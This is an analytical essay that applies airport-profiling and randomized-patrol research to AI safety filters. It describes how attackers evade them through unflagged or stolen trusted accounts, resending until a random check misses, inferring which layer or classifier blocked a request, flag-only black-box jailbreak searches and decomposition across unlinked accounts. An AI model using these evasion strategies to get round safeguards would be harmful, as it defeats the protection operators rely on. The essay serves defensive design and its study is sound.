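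Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, any attacker faces an 8% chance of a search, whatever the attacker's group does. If it uses a profile to pick 6% and picks only 2% at random, a group member whom the profile doesn't flag faces a 2% chance. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25%. Under those assumptions, security catches 29% of attackers with random selection, but only 26% with profiling if the group has found a member who isn't flagged and sends that person.

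The gap is small because thorough searches are rare in both systems. The profile does much better against attackers who don't test it. If it flagged half of them, it would catch 51% by the same formula. It needs to flag only 6% of attackers to match random selection, and Carnival Booth works by pushing the share flagged below 6%.

The real scores were secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several assumed distributions of scores. Profiling did worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged trips before attacking, and it was useless once the group required six. A more accurate profile hardly changed this, because the group needs only one member whom the profile misses.

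Profiling did harm here because the airport searched unflagged passengers less in order to search flagged ones more. If it had kept its 8% random searches and added searches of flagged passengers, an unflagged attacker would still have faced an 8% chance of being searched. An AI company can avoid this mistake by adding checks on suspicious accounts without weakening the checks on ordinary ones.

### Martonosi and Barnett's reply

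Martonosi and Barnett objected that probing can also discourage an attacker. In their model, the profile flags an attacker with probability *C*, and security also searches a random share *r* of unflagged passengers. Ordinary screening detects the attack with probability *p*₁ and a thorough search with probability *p*₂. An attempt then succeeds with probability

(1 − *C*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁) + (*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*)(1 − *p*₂).

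The first term covers attackers who get only ordinary screening, and the second covers those who get the thorough search. Attackers go ahead only if their chance of success is at least their deterrence threshold, *T*.

In the example, ordinary screening detects 20% of attacks and a thorough search detects 85%. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging the lone attacker for a thorough search, and there are no random searches. The attacker goes ahead only if the chance of success is above 25%. Without probing, that chance is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80, or 41%, so the attacker goes ahead.

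If the attacker takes a trial flight first, there is a 60% chance of a search. An attacker who is searched learns that a real attempt would have only a 15% chance of succeeding, below the threshold, and gives up. An attacker who is not searched has an 80% chance of succeeding and goes ahead. The overall chance of success is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%. Probing removes the 9% of cases in which a flagged attacker would have gone ahead and succeeded.

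The attacker still has good reason to probe. An attacker who gains 3 from a success and loses 1 from a failure would have a threshold of 25%. For this attacker, attacking without probing is worth 0.64 on average, and probing first is worth 0.88. Probing makes success less likely, but it reduces the chance of failing in an actual attack from 59% to 8%.

The example also depends on the threshold. If it were below 15%, a flagged attacker would attack anyway, so probing would change nothing. If it were above 41%, nobody would attack without probing, so probing could only make an attack more likely.

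Martonosi (2005), in *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, nevertheless proves that probing never raises a lone attacker's chance of success. The proof assumes that attackers decide before probing whether their overall chance of success meets their threshold. An attacker with a threshold of 50% would see that probing leads to success only 32% of the time and give up without trying it. But Martonosi also assumes that trial flights cost almost nothing, so I think the attacker would take one and then decide whether to attack. That would raise the chance of a successful attack from zero to 32%. This matters for AI services, where a harmless test message costs even less than a flight.

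### When a flagged user can open another account

The lone attacker in the example has only one identity, but a user whom an AI company flags may be able to open another account and see whether the company flags that one too.

Martonosi's thesis covers groups with several members. If the profile evaluates each member independently, a large enough group will almost certainly find one whom it doesn't flag. If it detects every tie between members, so that it flags all of them or none, extra members don't help the group. The table applies both cases to accounts, using the numbers from the example. The middle column adds a case where the operator recognizes and flags 90% of new accounts opened by someone it has already flagged, and flags the rest at the usual 60% rate.

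| Accounts the attacker is willing to open | Success if accounts are independent | Success if the operator recognizes 90% | Success if it recognizes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 51% | 34% | 32% |
| 3 | 63% | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 74% | 39% | 32% |
| 10 | 80% | 47% | 32% |

Without probing, the attacker's chance was 41%. If accounts are independent, opening a second account is enough to exceed that. Even if the operator recognizes 90% of new accounts, seven are enough. Martonosi and Barnett's argument therefore applies here only if an operator can link nearly all of a person's accounts, or if accounts are expensive.

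AI companies seem to have published little about how often flagged users get an unflagged account. Where an account needs only an email address, the independent case is probably closer to the truth. Requiring a payment card makes it easier to link accounts to the same person, and a government ID check makes it easier still.

Martonosi assumes that an airport passenger's rating stays the same from flight to flight. An AI company can update an account's rating after every exchange, which affects how much an attacker can learn by testing the account. An account that looked safe during testing may lose that status soon after an attack begins. Updating ratings helps against attacks that take many exchanges, but not against those that work immediately.

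Whether users can tell they are getting extra scrutiny also depends on the kind of scrutiny. Unlike a bag search, a risk rating is hidden from the account holder, but someone with two accounts may notice if the higher-risk one gets more refusals. Closer monitoring is harder to notice because it changes nothing for the user until it leads to a block or a ban.

### Better checks for everyone or a better profile

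Martonosi and Barnett also asked which improvement would help most. They rearranged their formula to give the chance that screening stops an attacker:

*Q* = *p*₁ + (*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁).

If there are few random searches, this is approximately *p*₁ + *C*ε, where ε is *p*₂ − *p*₁, the extra detection that a thorough search provides. Small improvements then change *Q* by

Δ*Q* ≈ Δ*p*₁ + *C*Δε + εΔ*C*.

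One more percentage point of baseline detection adds one point to *Q*. A point of extra detection in the thorough search adds *C* points, because only flagged attackers get that search. A point of accuracy in the profile adds ε points, because a flagged attacker may still get through. Both *C* and ε are below 1, so the baseline improvement raises *Q* the most.

Martonosi and Barnett roughly guessed that, for airports, *C* is 50%, *p*₁ is 20% and *p*₂ is 50%, which makes *Q* 35%. Security could raise *Q* to 40% by improving baseline detection by 5 points, or by improving the profile alone by about 17 points.

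The result assumes that a better baseline improves the thorough search by the same amount. That is plausible at an airport, where the thorough search includes the ordinary one. But in an AI system, the extra stage for risky accounts may already catch the attacks that a better baseline would catch. If *p*₂ stays fixed, raising baseline detection by one point adds only 1 − *C* points to *Q*. With a profile that flags 90% of attackers, that is 0.1 points, compared with 0.3 for raising the profile's accuracy by one point.

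Equal improvements may also differ greatly in cost, because a baseline stage runs on all traffic and its false alarms can affect any user.

For AI services, Carnival Booth better supports improving the baseline. An attacker who can find an unflagged account has reduced *C* to zero, so *Q* is *p*₁ plus what random checks add, and improving the profile doesn't help catch that attacker. Chakrabarti and Strauss reached the same conclusion for airports, where raising the detection rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% would increase the share of attackers caught under random selection from 29% to about 43%.

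A perfect profile would not be enough either, because an attacker would still succeed with probability 1 − *p*₂. On September 11, 2001, the airline profile flagged six of the nineteen hijackers, and all six boarded their planes.

Martonosi and Barnett add that deterrence can multiply the benefit of better screening. They assume that attackers' thresholds are spread evenly between 25% and 75%. When *Q* is 35%, an attempt has a 65% chance of success and 80% of attackers go ahead, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 52%. When *Q* rises to 40%, only 70% go ahead and 60% of them succeed, which gives 42%. A 5-point improvement in screening therefore cuts successful attacks by 10 points. Attackers who lose almost nothing by failing have thresholds far below 25%, so for many chatbot users the benefit would be only 5 points.

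### Profiling against attackers who adapt

Chakrabarti and Strauss held fixed the number of searches and how the airport used its profile. Later models let the operator adjust both. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) presents one such model, in which inspectors search everyone the profile classifies as a likely attacker and a device screens everyone else. This is roughly how the American system worked. Profiling improves all four of the model's measures, including cost and detection, only if the profile is good enough relative to the device. If the device is very good, profiling can make all four worse.

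The results improve if everyone goes through a device that has one setting for likely attackers and another for everyone else. Profiling then inconveniences normal passengers less and increases overall welfare even when the device is very good. The equivalent for an AI filter is to run the same classifier on all accounts with a lower threshold for risky ones, instead of sending every exchange from a risky account straight to a human reviewer.

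*Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* (Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues, 2013) then allowed attackers to game the profile by changing their attributes and behaviour. It compared both ways of using a profile with having none. With the best settings, profiling did at least as well as no profiling on total cost, detection, and the share of normal passengers inspected. The benefit grew as the profile became harder to game.

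This is consistent with Carnival Booth. An operator that knows attackers can game its profile can rely on the profile less, and if it uses separate settings for each group, it can make those settings nearly the same. The airport in Carnival Booth kept devoting three-quarters of its searches to passengers its profile flagged, even though none of them were attackers any more. The more favourable result therefore depends on the operator knowing how easily attackers can change groups, which is hard to measure for AI accounts.

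### Risk tiers and trusted access at AI companies

Stricter checks for suspicious accounts and looser checks for trusted ones carry different risks. Attackers who avoid the stricter checks by opening new accounts still face the same safeguards as ordinary users, but attackers who get into the trusted group face weaker ones.

OpenAI tightens its safeguards for accounts it assesses as higher risk. For these accounts, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of potentially risky cybersecurity requests, and the monitoring system uses more context. The added context could help it detect harmful projects that a user splits into innocent-looking steps.

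OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity called Daybreak. Security researchers often need help with tasks that an attacker would also request, such as showing that a flaw is exploitable, and the content of a request may not reveal whether a researcher or an attacker sent it. As of November 2026, Daybreak had two tiers above standard access.

| Access | Who can get it | Safeguards |
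|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Standard on all available models |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations doing defensive work | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but standard on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations, after stronger verification | Fewer refusals on Astra too, and access to specialized cybersecurity models |

Both tiers keep some safeguards, and the model refuses less only if the customer turns that option on. OpenAI requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialized model. Admission gets harder as the possible harm increases. This makes sense because a wrongly admitted attacker could do more damage with a more capable model.

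Anthropic separates users by product. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. Any safety margin the company builds into Fable's filters restricts public users. The company planned a broader programme for vetted users but had no clear timeline for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

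### Stolen and borrowed trusted accounts

Even a few attackers in the trusted group can undo much of the protection that the standard filters provide. Suppose attackers evade the standard filters on 1% of attempts and the looser filters for trusted users on 50%. If one attacker in fifty gets a trusted account, the average evasion rate across all attackers is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or almost 2%, which is nearly double the rate without trusted access.

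Better public filters make trusted accounts more valuable to attackers. At an evasion rate of 1%, an attacker expects 99 failures before the first success, which costs $990 if each failure loses a $10 account. With a trusted account, the attacker expects only one failure. If that failure also loses the account, buying trusted accounts is cheaper as long as each costs less than $990. If the company reduces the public evasion rate to 0.1%, that break-even price rises to $9,990. A company that strengthens its public filters should therefore also make trusted access harder to obtain or steal.

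OpenAI's requirements for individuals address several ways of getting such an account. Applicants must verify their identity, which includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes it harder for one person to apply repeatedly under different names, which moves accounts closer to the linked case in the earlier table. The check doesn't show the person's intent, and someone with a clean record can pass it and attack later.

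Individuals must also register a physical security key that stores a login credential nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI disables password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message on these accounts, so a stolen password is useless. An owner can still lend someone the key or run requests for them. OpenAI forbids sharing or reselling access but still has to detect violations.

Organizations are harder to protect because many people may share one approval. OpenAI lets administrators restrict Daybreak to particular employees and projects, and tells them not to enable it for products that serve outside customers. It also accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

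Restricted access has already failed at least once, according to press reports. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, since its release. They got in partly because one member was an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. Checking a contractor's identity does little good if the contractor then lets others in.

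A trusted person can also help an attacker without knowing it. The Congressional Research Service recounts how a man hid dynamite in his mother's suitcase in 1955 and destroyed an airliner, killing all 44 people on board. Even a perfect assessment of the mother's intentions would have missed the bomb. In the same way, malicious software on a vetted researcher's computer could send requests through a session the researcher opened with a genuine key. An operator therefore needs to keep checking what trusted accounts do, especially when their behaviour changes.

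### Fairness to legitimate users

Because attackers are rare, most users in a high-risk group will be harmless, just as most blocked exchanges are. If a service has 100 attackers among a million users, a profile that flags 60% of attackers and 1% of everyone else flags about 167 harmless users for each attacker it flags.

Profiling subjects the same people to checks repeatedly, rather than spreading the inconvenience as random selection does. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite Charles Simonyi, Microsoft's chief architect, who described security staff repeatedly unpacking and repacking all his carry-on bags. A persistent flag on an AI account could similarly disrupt one person's work again and again. This is a reason to let risk ratings expire and to try closer monitoring before stricter refusals.

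Trusted access can relieve some of this burden, but not everyone can get it. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a compatible hardware key. A capable researcher in an excluded country therefore faces the same refusals as an anonymous user. Individuals also can't apply for Daybreak Red, so independent researchers generally can't get reduced refusals on Astra.

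Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individual users after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. The company apologized and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that it would restore their access. When OpenAI rejects an applicant, its support staff can't override the decision or give details about the checks behind it.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation of why an account looks risky would help an attacker build one that doesn't. But telling an applicant about an ordinary identity problem, such as an expired document or a name that doesn't match, reveals almost nothing about how the company detects attacks. A company could explain these problems and let people correct them, while keeping its behavioural signals secret and having a human reviewer reconsider disputed ratings.

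## Randomizing the checks: where it helps and where it does not

Attackers look for the accounts, subject areas and hours that get the least scrutiny. Random checks leave them no fixed gap to find, which is why the defender randomizes in both the inspection game and threat screening games. But an attacker who can retry within seconds can keep trying until an attempt happens to get a weak check or none.

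An operator can randomize which exchanges get the resource-intensive check, which filter examines an exchange, or where the threshold is set. It must also decide whether to randomize again for every attempt or only once per account, and this choice can matter more than the probabilities it uses.

### Two filters and an attack that evades one of them

Suppose an operator has two filters, A and B, that cost the same to run. An attacker has a jailbreak that always evades A and never evades B. The table gives the attacker's chance of at least one success.

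| Arrangement | One attempt | Five attempts on one account | One attempt on each of five accounts | Filter runs per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B at random, drawn again for each attempt | 50% | 97% | 97% | 1 |
| A or B at random, fixed for each account | 50% | 50% | 97% | 1 |
| Both filters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 |

If the operator redraws the checks for every message, an attacker can resend the same message until it gets through. Fixing the draw for each account makes resending useless, but the attacker can open new accounts instead. That takes an average of two new accounts, or $20 at $10 each, so fixing the draw protects very little unless accounts are expensive or the operator can link them.

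Running both filters and blocking anything that either one flags stops this attack completely, but it takes twice the compute and raises more false alarms. An operator that can accept both drawbacks has no reason to choose between the filters at random.

If the operator can run only one of two checks, A or B, on each exchange, choosing by coin toss may still be the wrong choice. Suppose half of attackers can evade only A and the other half only B. Always using A stops the second half for good, while a new coin toss on each attempt lets 97% of all attackers through within five attempts. The case for randomizing is that attackers adapt, and if the operator always uses A, they will all work on evading A.

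If the operator bans accounts for triggering blocks, renewed draws are better than fixed draws, at least against attackers who need several answers. Suppose one block leads to a ban, and the attacker needs five harmful answers. With a fixed draw, the attacker loses one account on average before finding one that filter A guards, then gets all five answers from it. With a renewed draw, every request risks a block, and the attacker loses five accounts on average.

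A fixed draw is also easy to discover. An attacker with one jailbreak for each filter can try the first and, if it fails, switch to the second, so two attempts are enough on any account. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, distinguish an attacker who sees the defender's actual arrangement from one who knows only the odds of each arrangement. In their simplest example, a defender has one perfect sensor for two routes, and the attacker gains 3 from each undetected intrusion and loses 1 from each detected one. An attacker who can see the sensor takes the other route and gains 3. If the defender places the sensor by a hidden coin toss, the attacker does best by using both routes, which yields 2, and the defender's payoff rises from −1 to 0. The operator loses that advantage once an attacker works out which filter guards an account,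 and does not regain it until the next draw.

### Random escalation

Random escalation defends against attackers who have learned to evade stage one. The operator takes a random sample of the exchanges that stage one did not flag and sends them to the more resource-intensive stage.

In the invented service from earlier, stage one flags about 5% of traffic and stage two uses 100 units per check, so screening uses about 6 units per exchange. Suppose an attacker always gets past stage one, and stage two would detect each of their messages with 90% probability, independently of the others.

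| Share of unflagged traffic escalated | Cost per exchange | Attempts blocked | At least one flag in 10 attempts | At least one flag in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.5 | 0.45% | 4% | 36% |
| 2% | 7.9 | 1.8% | 17% | 84% |
| 10% | 15.5 | 9% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 53.5 | 45% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 101 | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Escalating 2% of unflagged traffic raises the cost by almost a third and blocks 1.8% of attempts. Someone who wants a single harmful answer gets it on the first try 98.2% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the chance that stage two flags at least one is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or 84%, though the attacker gets about 55 answers on average before the first flag. Random checks are therefore more useful against long campaigns, in which one flag can expose an attacker who still needs many more answers, than against harm that a single answer can do.

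The 84% figure holds only if stage two's misses are scattered across messages. If the 10% it misses instead come from one attacker in ten whose method always fools it, the chance of a flag in 100 attempts falls to 78%, and escalating more messages cannot raise it above 90%.

A flag also has to trigger more than a block, because an attacker can resend a blocked message and will almost certainly get an answer. The same 2% escalation sends about 19,000 harmless exchanges a day to stage two, which would wrongly flag about 190 of them at its usual false-positive rate. One attacker sending 100 messages that day would add about two flags, and no single flag can be identified as an attack or a false alarm on its own.

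Counting flags by account helps. An honest user who sends 100 messages has about a 2% chance of a false flag from random escalation, while the attacker has an 84% chance of a real one. If the operator investigates only after two such flags, the attacker's chance of being investigated falls to 54% and the honest user's to 0.02%. The 0.02% figure is too low for a working biologist, whose false alarms probably come in clusters. But the attacker can spread 100 attempts over 100 accounts. The chance of a flag is still 84%, but the flag exposes an account that the attacker has used only once.

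Random escalation works much better if the operator draws again for each exchange instead of fixing the draw. If the operator picked 2% of accounts and escalated everything from them, it would use about the same compute, but an attacker with one account would have only a 2% chance of ever facing stage two. With a new draw for each exchange, a persistent attacker will probably get through at least once, and the operator will probably flag at least one attempt. Getting through once is all that matters when there are two filters and no bans, but the first flag may matter more in a long campaign against an operator that investigates flags.

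An operator could compromise by picking a new random set of accounts each day and checking everything they send that day. An attacker who worked on one account for ten days would then have an 18% chance of facing stage two on at least one day. This is far below the 84%, but the reviewer would see a whole day's conversation, which helps detect harm spread over several exchanges.

### Randomized patrols and how their designers tested them

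Police and coast guards have used random schedules for years. Their problem is close to random escalation because they also have to decide where to use a limited number of checks. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two such systems. ARMOR, which Los Angeles airport has used since 2007, schedules police checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and selects where police patrol with dogs. IRIS assigns US air marshals to flights, and each marshal's tour must end where it began. Both are designed for attackers who watch for a while and learn the odds, but cannot tell where the guards will be on a given day.

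A third system, PROTECT, has scheduled US Coast Guard patrols in Boston since April 2011 and was later extended to New York. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) designed it for attackers who usually choose better targets but sometimes make mistakes. In their experiments, schedules based on this assumption performed better under real-world uncertainty than those designed for perfectly rational attackers.

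Nobody can easily measure how many attacks such a system prevents, because attacks on airports and ports are so rare. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) warn that the usual tests in computer science, such as running time and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant to whether a deployed system reduces risk. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist who helped build all three systems, proposed a more modest test in *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asks whether the software does better than what it replaced, usually a human scheduler or a simple dice roll. His group's evidence ranges from simulated attackers to field tests. Shieh and colleagues compared PROTECT's schedules with human-made ones, and a team of mock attackers assessed the patrols.

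These systems check valuable targets more often than a uniform random draw would, but still keep the schedule unpredictable. A filter can do the same by randomly escalating a larger share of exchanges about biology than of exchanges about recipes.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from drunk driving, which is common enough to measure. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial with police stations in Rajasthan, India. Some stations kept their sobriety checkpoints at the single best location, and others rotated them among three. Accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths by 25% where the checkpoints rotated, but neither changed significantly where they stayed put. Fixed checkpoints might have worked better because, as J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* explains, offenders may keep returning to popular roads whatever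 the police do.

Banerjee and colleagues found clear evidence that drivers learned where the police were and changed their behaviour. In the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017) adds that the best policy puts half of the checks on roads that had less offending beforehand. This resembles the earlier result that an operator facing adaptive attackers should guard routes that few attackers have used.

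The trial supports moving the checks around. But it doesn't show that random checks can stop someone who retries quickly, because a drunk driver caught at a checkpoint can't return thirty seconds later to see if the police have gone.

### Randomizing the threshold

If a detector's threshold is fixed, attackers can aim to score just below it. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Lisý, Kessl and Pevný studied this problem using the example of someone guessing passwords on a server. The attacker gains more by guessing faster, but a detector raises an alarm above some rate. An attacker who knows that rate does best by staying just under it. If the detector sometimes uses a much stricter limit, the attacker may prefer to guess more slowly.

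Researchers computed the best random mixture of thresholds for real intrusion detectors, assuming that half of the attackers adapt and half don't. When the defender committed to the mixture in advance, randomizing cut the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20% compared with the best single threshold, with an average of 15% across 34 detector curves. In equilibrium without commitment, the average reduction was 9%. For one detector, the defender used the most lenient setting 54% of the time, yet adaptive attackers cut the strength of their attacks by more than half. Mixing just two thresholds was enough to reduce the expected loss substantially.

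For an AI filter, the strength of an attack might be how explicit or detailed a request is. Suppose a detailed answer is worth 10 to an attacker, a vague one 4, and a block −2. The vague request passes at either setting, but the detailed one passes only at the lenient setting. If the attacker gets one attempt, the operator needs to use the strict setting just over half the time to make the vague request the better choice.

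If the attacker can retry until the detailed request gets through, the strict setting has to apply more than 75% of the time. If the attacker loses only 0.1 per block, that figure rises to 98.4%, and the operator might as well be strict all the time. The savings that Lisý and colleagues found depend on a detected attacker losing something, which in their model was the use of an internet address.

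Their paper also shows that adaptive attackers respond differently to a random mixture of two thresholds than to a single threshold in between. Engineers often treat the two as equivalent because they can produce the same average error rates, but a mixture gives attackers a reason to aim at one of its two thresholds rather than at the middle. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) nevertheless finds that, in a more general model, the best classifier works like a randomized threshold.

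### The dispute over randomized classifiers

Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a classifier should make random decisions. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, argues that it should, because a spammer who has to guess which features a filter uses will find it harder to remove them. Adding randomness during both training and use improved robustness on intrusion and spam data.

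Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked how much an operator gains by choosing at random between two classifiers. They first proved that an attacker who sees enough of a classifier's decisions can copy it, provided that it belongs to a family the defender could learn efficiently in the first place. Randomizing makes the copy imperfect. If the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the operator uses one of them with probability *p*, the attacker's best copy is wrong on a share

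Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

This is largest when *p* is one half. Even then, if the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs, the best copy is right 95% of the time.

An operator with two classifiers should choose between them with equal probability if attackers craft a single input to evade one of them, even if one classifier is more accurate. If attacks are indiscriminate, like most spam, the operator should usually use the more accurate classifier. Intermediate odds are rarely best, which surprised the researchers because the best odds in other security games tend to shift gradually.

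Tossing a coin to choose between two classifiers can help against a targeted attack such as a jailbreak, but the benefit is small when the classifiers are similar. In the model, a targeted attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, the attack succeeds 95% of the time. Two accurate classifiers cannot disagree often, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they do. If their error rates are 2% and 3%, they disagree on at most 5% of inputs, and a targeted attack succeeds at least 97.5% of the time. In experiments with spam filters trained on Enron emails, randomizing made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as more training data made the two filters alike.

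These figures are based on the assumption that the second classifier catches an attack on the first about as often as the two disagree in general. Filters that work differently could disagree far more on attacks than on ordinary traffic, as filters A and B do in the example, so an operator would need to measure Δ on attacks. The model also covers only one attempt, and even a 50% chance of failure is little protection if the attacker can try again without penalty.

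Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) centre *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* on the objection that a random classifier has another chance to get an input wrong each time someone resends it. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the classifier reuses the same random numbers, it gives the same answer every time, so resending the input achieves nothing.

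In the earlier cascade, ten attempts had a 79% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but only 14.5% if the attacker resent one message to a perfectly repeatable system. The attacker could still reword the message, so fixing the random numbers protects only to the extent that rewording takes more work than resending.

Lucas and colleagues tested randomization on image classifiers, which attackers try to fool with small changes to a picture. In a defence called randomized smoothing, the classifier judges many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The version with fresh noise was always less robust to repeated attempts than the one with fixed noise, even with the 100 copies that the defence's inventors recommended.

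Lucas and colleagues then tested whether the randomness helped against a single, carefully optimized attack. For smoothing, it made almost no difference once the vote included about five copies, so the benefit came from the voting. A second defence did equally well without randomness. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses an image-generating model to clean it. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three did as well as fresh noise. The researchers stress that most of the protection doesn't depend on randomness, but DiffPure's 21-point drop is not negligible.

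Lucas and colleagues also object that randomness makes a weak defence look strong. Standard test attacks improve an input step by step, and noise hides whether a step helped. Without randomness, an evaluator can search a small region exhaustively and see what the standard attack missed. On one non-random defence, a single run of the standard attack found only 63% of the images that any method could break, while the exhaustive search found 95%. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and otherwise testing a non-random version as well.

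The Nag Factor applies to any chatbot, because an attacker who resends a message only needs to see whether it worked. The comparisons with optimized attacks carry over less well to AI filters, because they assume that the attacker knows the classifier's internal workings, which outsiders normally don't. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness has been effective against attackers who can only send queries, because it makes the responses harder to learn from.

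### Repeated attempts on language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same request can vary even if the operator adds no randomness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested how much this alone helps an attacker by sending a model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with ordinary settings and no jailbreak. By the author's informal judgement, about 42% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

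An attack that already works fairly often will nearly always succeed at least once in ten attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured prompt injections against open-weight models, with 24 trials per condition. The best family of attacks succeeded on about 50% of attempts without a guardrail and 46% with one. Resending a single prompt ten times succeeded about 94% of the time, compared with 99.9% for fully independent attempts at a 50% success rate. The sample is small, so the plausible range for the 94% figure is 82% to 99%.

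Average success across many requests usually rises more slowly with repeated attempts than success on a single request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why the average follows a power law in the number of attempts, although the chance that any one request keeps failing shrinks exponentially. The hardest requests slow the rise in the average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this with a beta distribution of success rates across requests. In an invented example where the success rate averages 10% per attempt and the beta parameters are 0.5 and 4.5, about 80% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts, whereas nearly all would if they were equally hard.

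Choosing between filters at random for each attempt can remove some protection. A request that one filter would always block gets through whenever the system picks another that misses it, so the attacker has reason to retry. The same concern applies to what *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) calls moving-target defence, which keeps changing a model's configuration to make weaknesses harder to exploit. If some configurations are weaker than others, a patient attacker will eventually encounter a weak one.

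Making the model itself harder to break can do more against persistent attackers. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attack that tried up to 7,200 random variations of each harmful request. Retraining with the paper's method cut the share of requests that succeeded from 98% to 14% on the small model Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. With another training method on Llama2-7B, the share rose only from 17.3% after 1,200 attempts to 22.0% after 7,200.

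## Limiting what attackers learn from repeated attempts

Random checks make the result of one attempt less useful for predicting the next, but attackers still learn something from every attempt. How much they learn depends on what the operator does when a filter fires. The operator can refuse, delay the answer, switch to a weaker model, ban the account, or return a misleading answer.

### What each response reveals

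An attacker learns from a plain refusal only that the attempt failed, but some refusals reveal more. When a request to Fable 5 fails through Anthropic's API, the response shows whether the model itself declined or a classifier blocked the request. If a classifier blocked it, the response also includes the classifier's category.

Telling users which layer blocked a message can make a layered system much weaker. Suppose a message has to evade two layers, and each new variant has an independent 1% chance of evading each one. Finding a variant that evades both takes 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked the message, and can change the features one layer detects without affecting the other, can evade them one at a time in about 200 attempts. Changes to real messages rarely affect only one layer, so the reduction is probably smaller.

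Delays can also reveal which stage flagged a request. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra check can slow a response. Someone who gets an answer after an unusual pause can guess that an early stage flagged the request and a later one cleared it. An immediate answer suggests that the early stage flagged nothing. This helps an attacker, who has to fool only one stage of a cascade. The operator could hide the difference by delaying every answer equally, but that would slow responses for all users.

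An attacker can learn about as much from a visible fallback as from a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a label names the model that answered. Biology requests fall back to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so the label also hints at which classifier fired. Users can then edit the message and try again.

An attacker who is banned immediately can infer that the last message was the cause, but one who is banned later learns only that something in the account's history looked suspicious. Either ban stops the attacker from learning anything more from that account.

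### What feedback is worth

An attacker who gets feedback can drop what fails and build on what works, so each attempt becomes more likely to evade the filters over time. Feedback can also discourage an attacker, as in Martonosi and Barnett's model of probing, but most chatbot users lose too little from a failed attempt to be deterred.

An attacker can find jailbreaks even when the only feedback is whether the filter flagged each query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that used only this feedback to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It took about 660,000 queries and cost $330, using accounts that were exempt from bans.

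In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback helps attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, send them from accounts that the service cannot link, and combine the answers elsewhere. On 91 tasks, an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one that learned from which requests the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4%.

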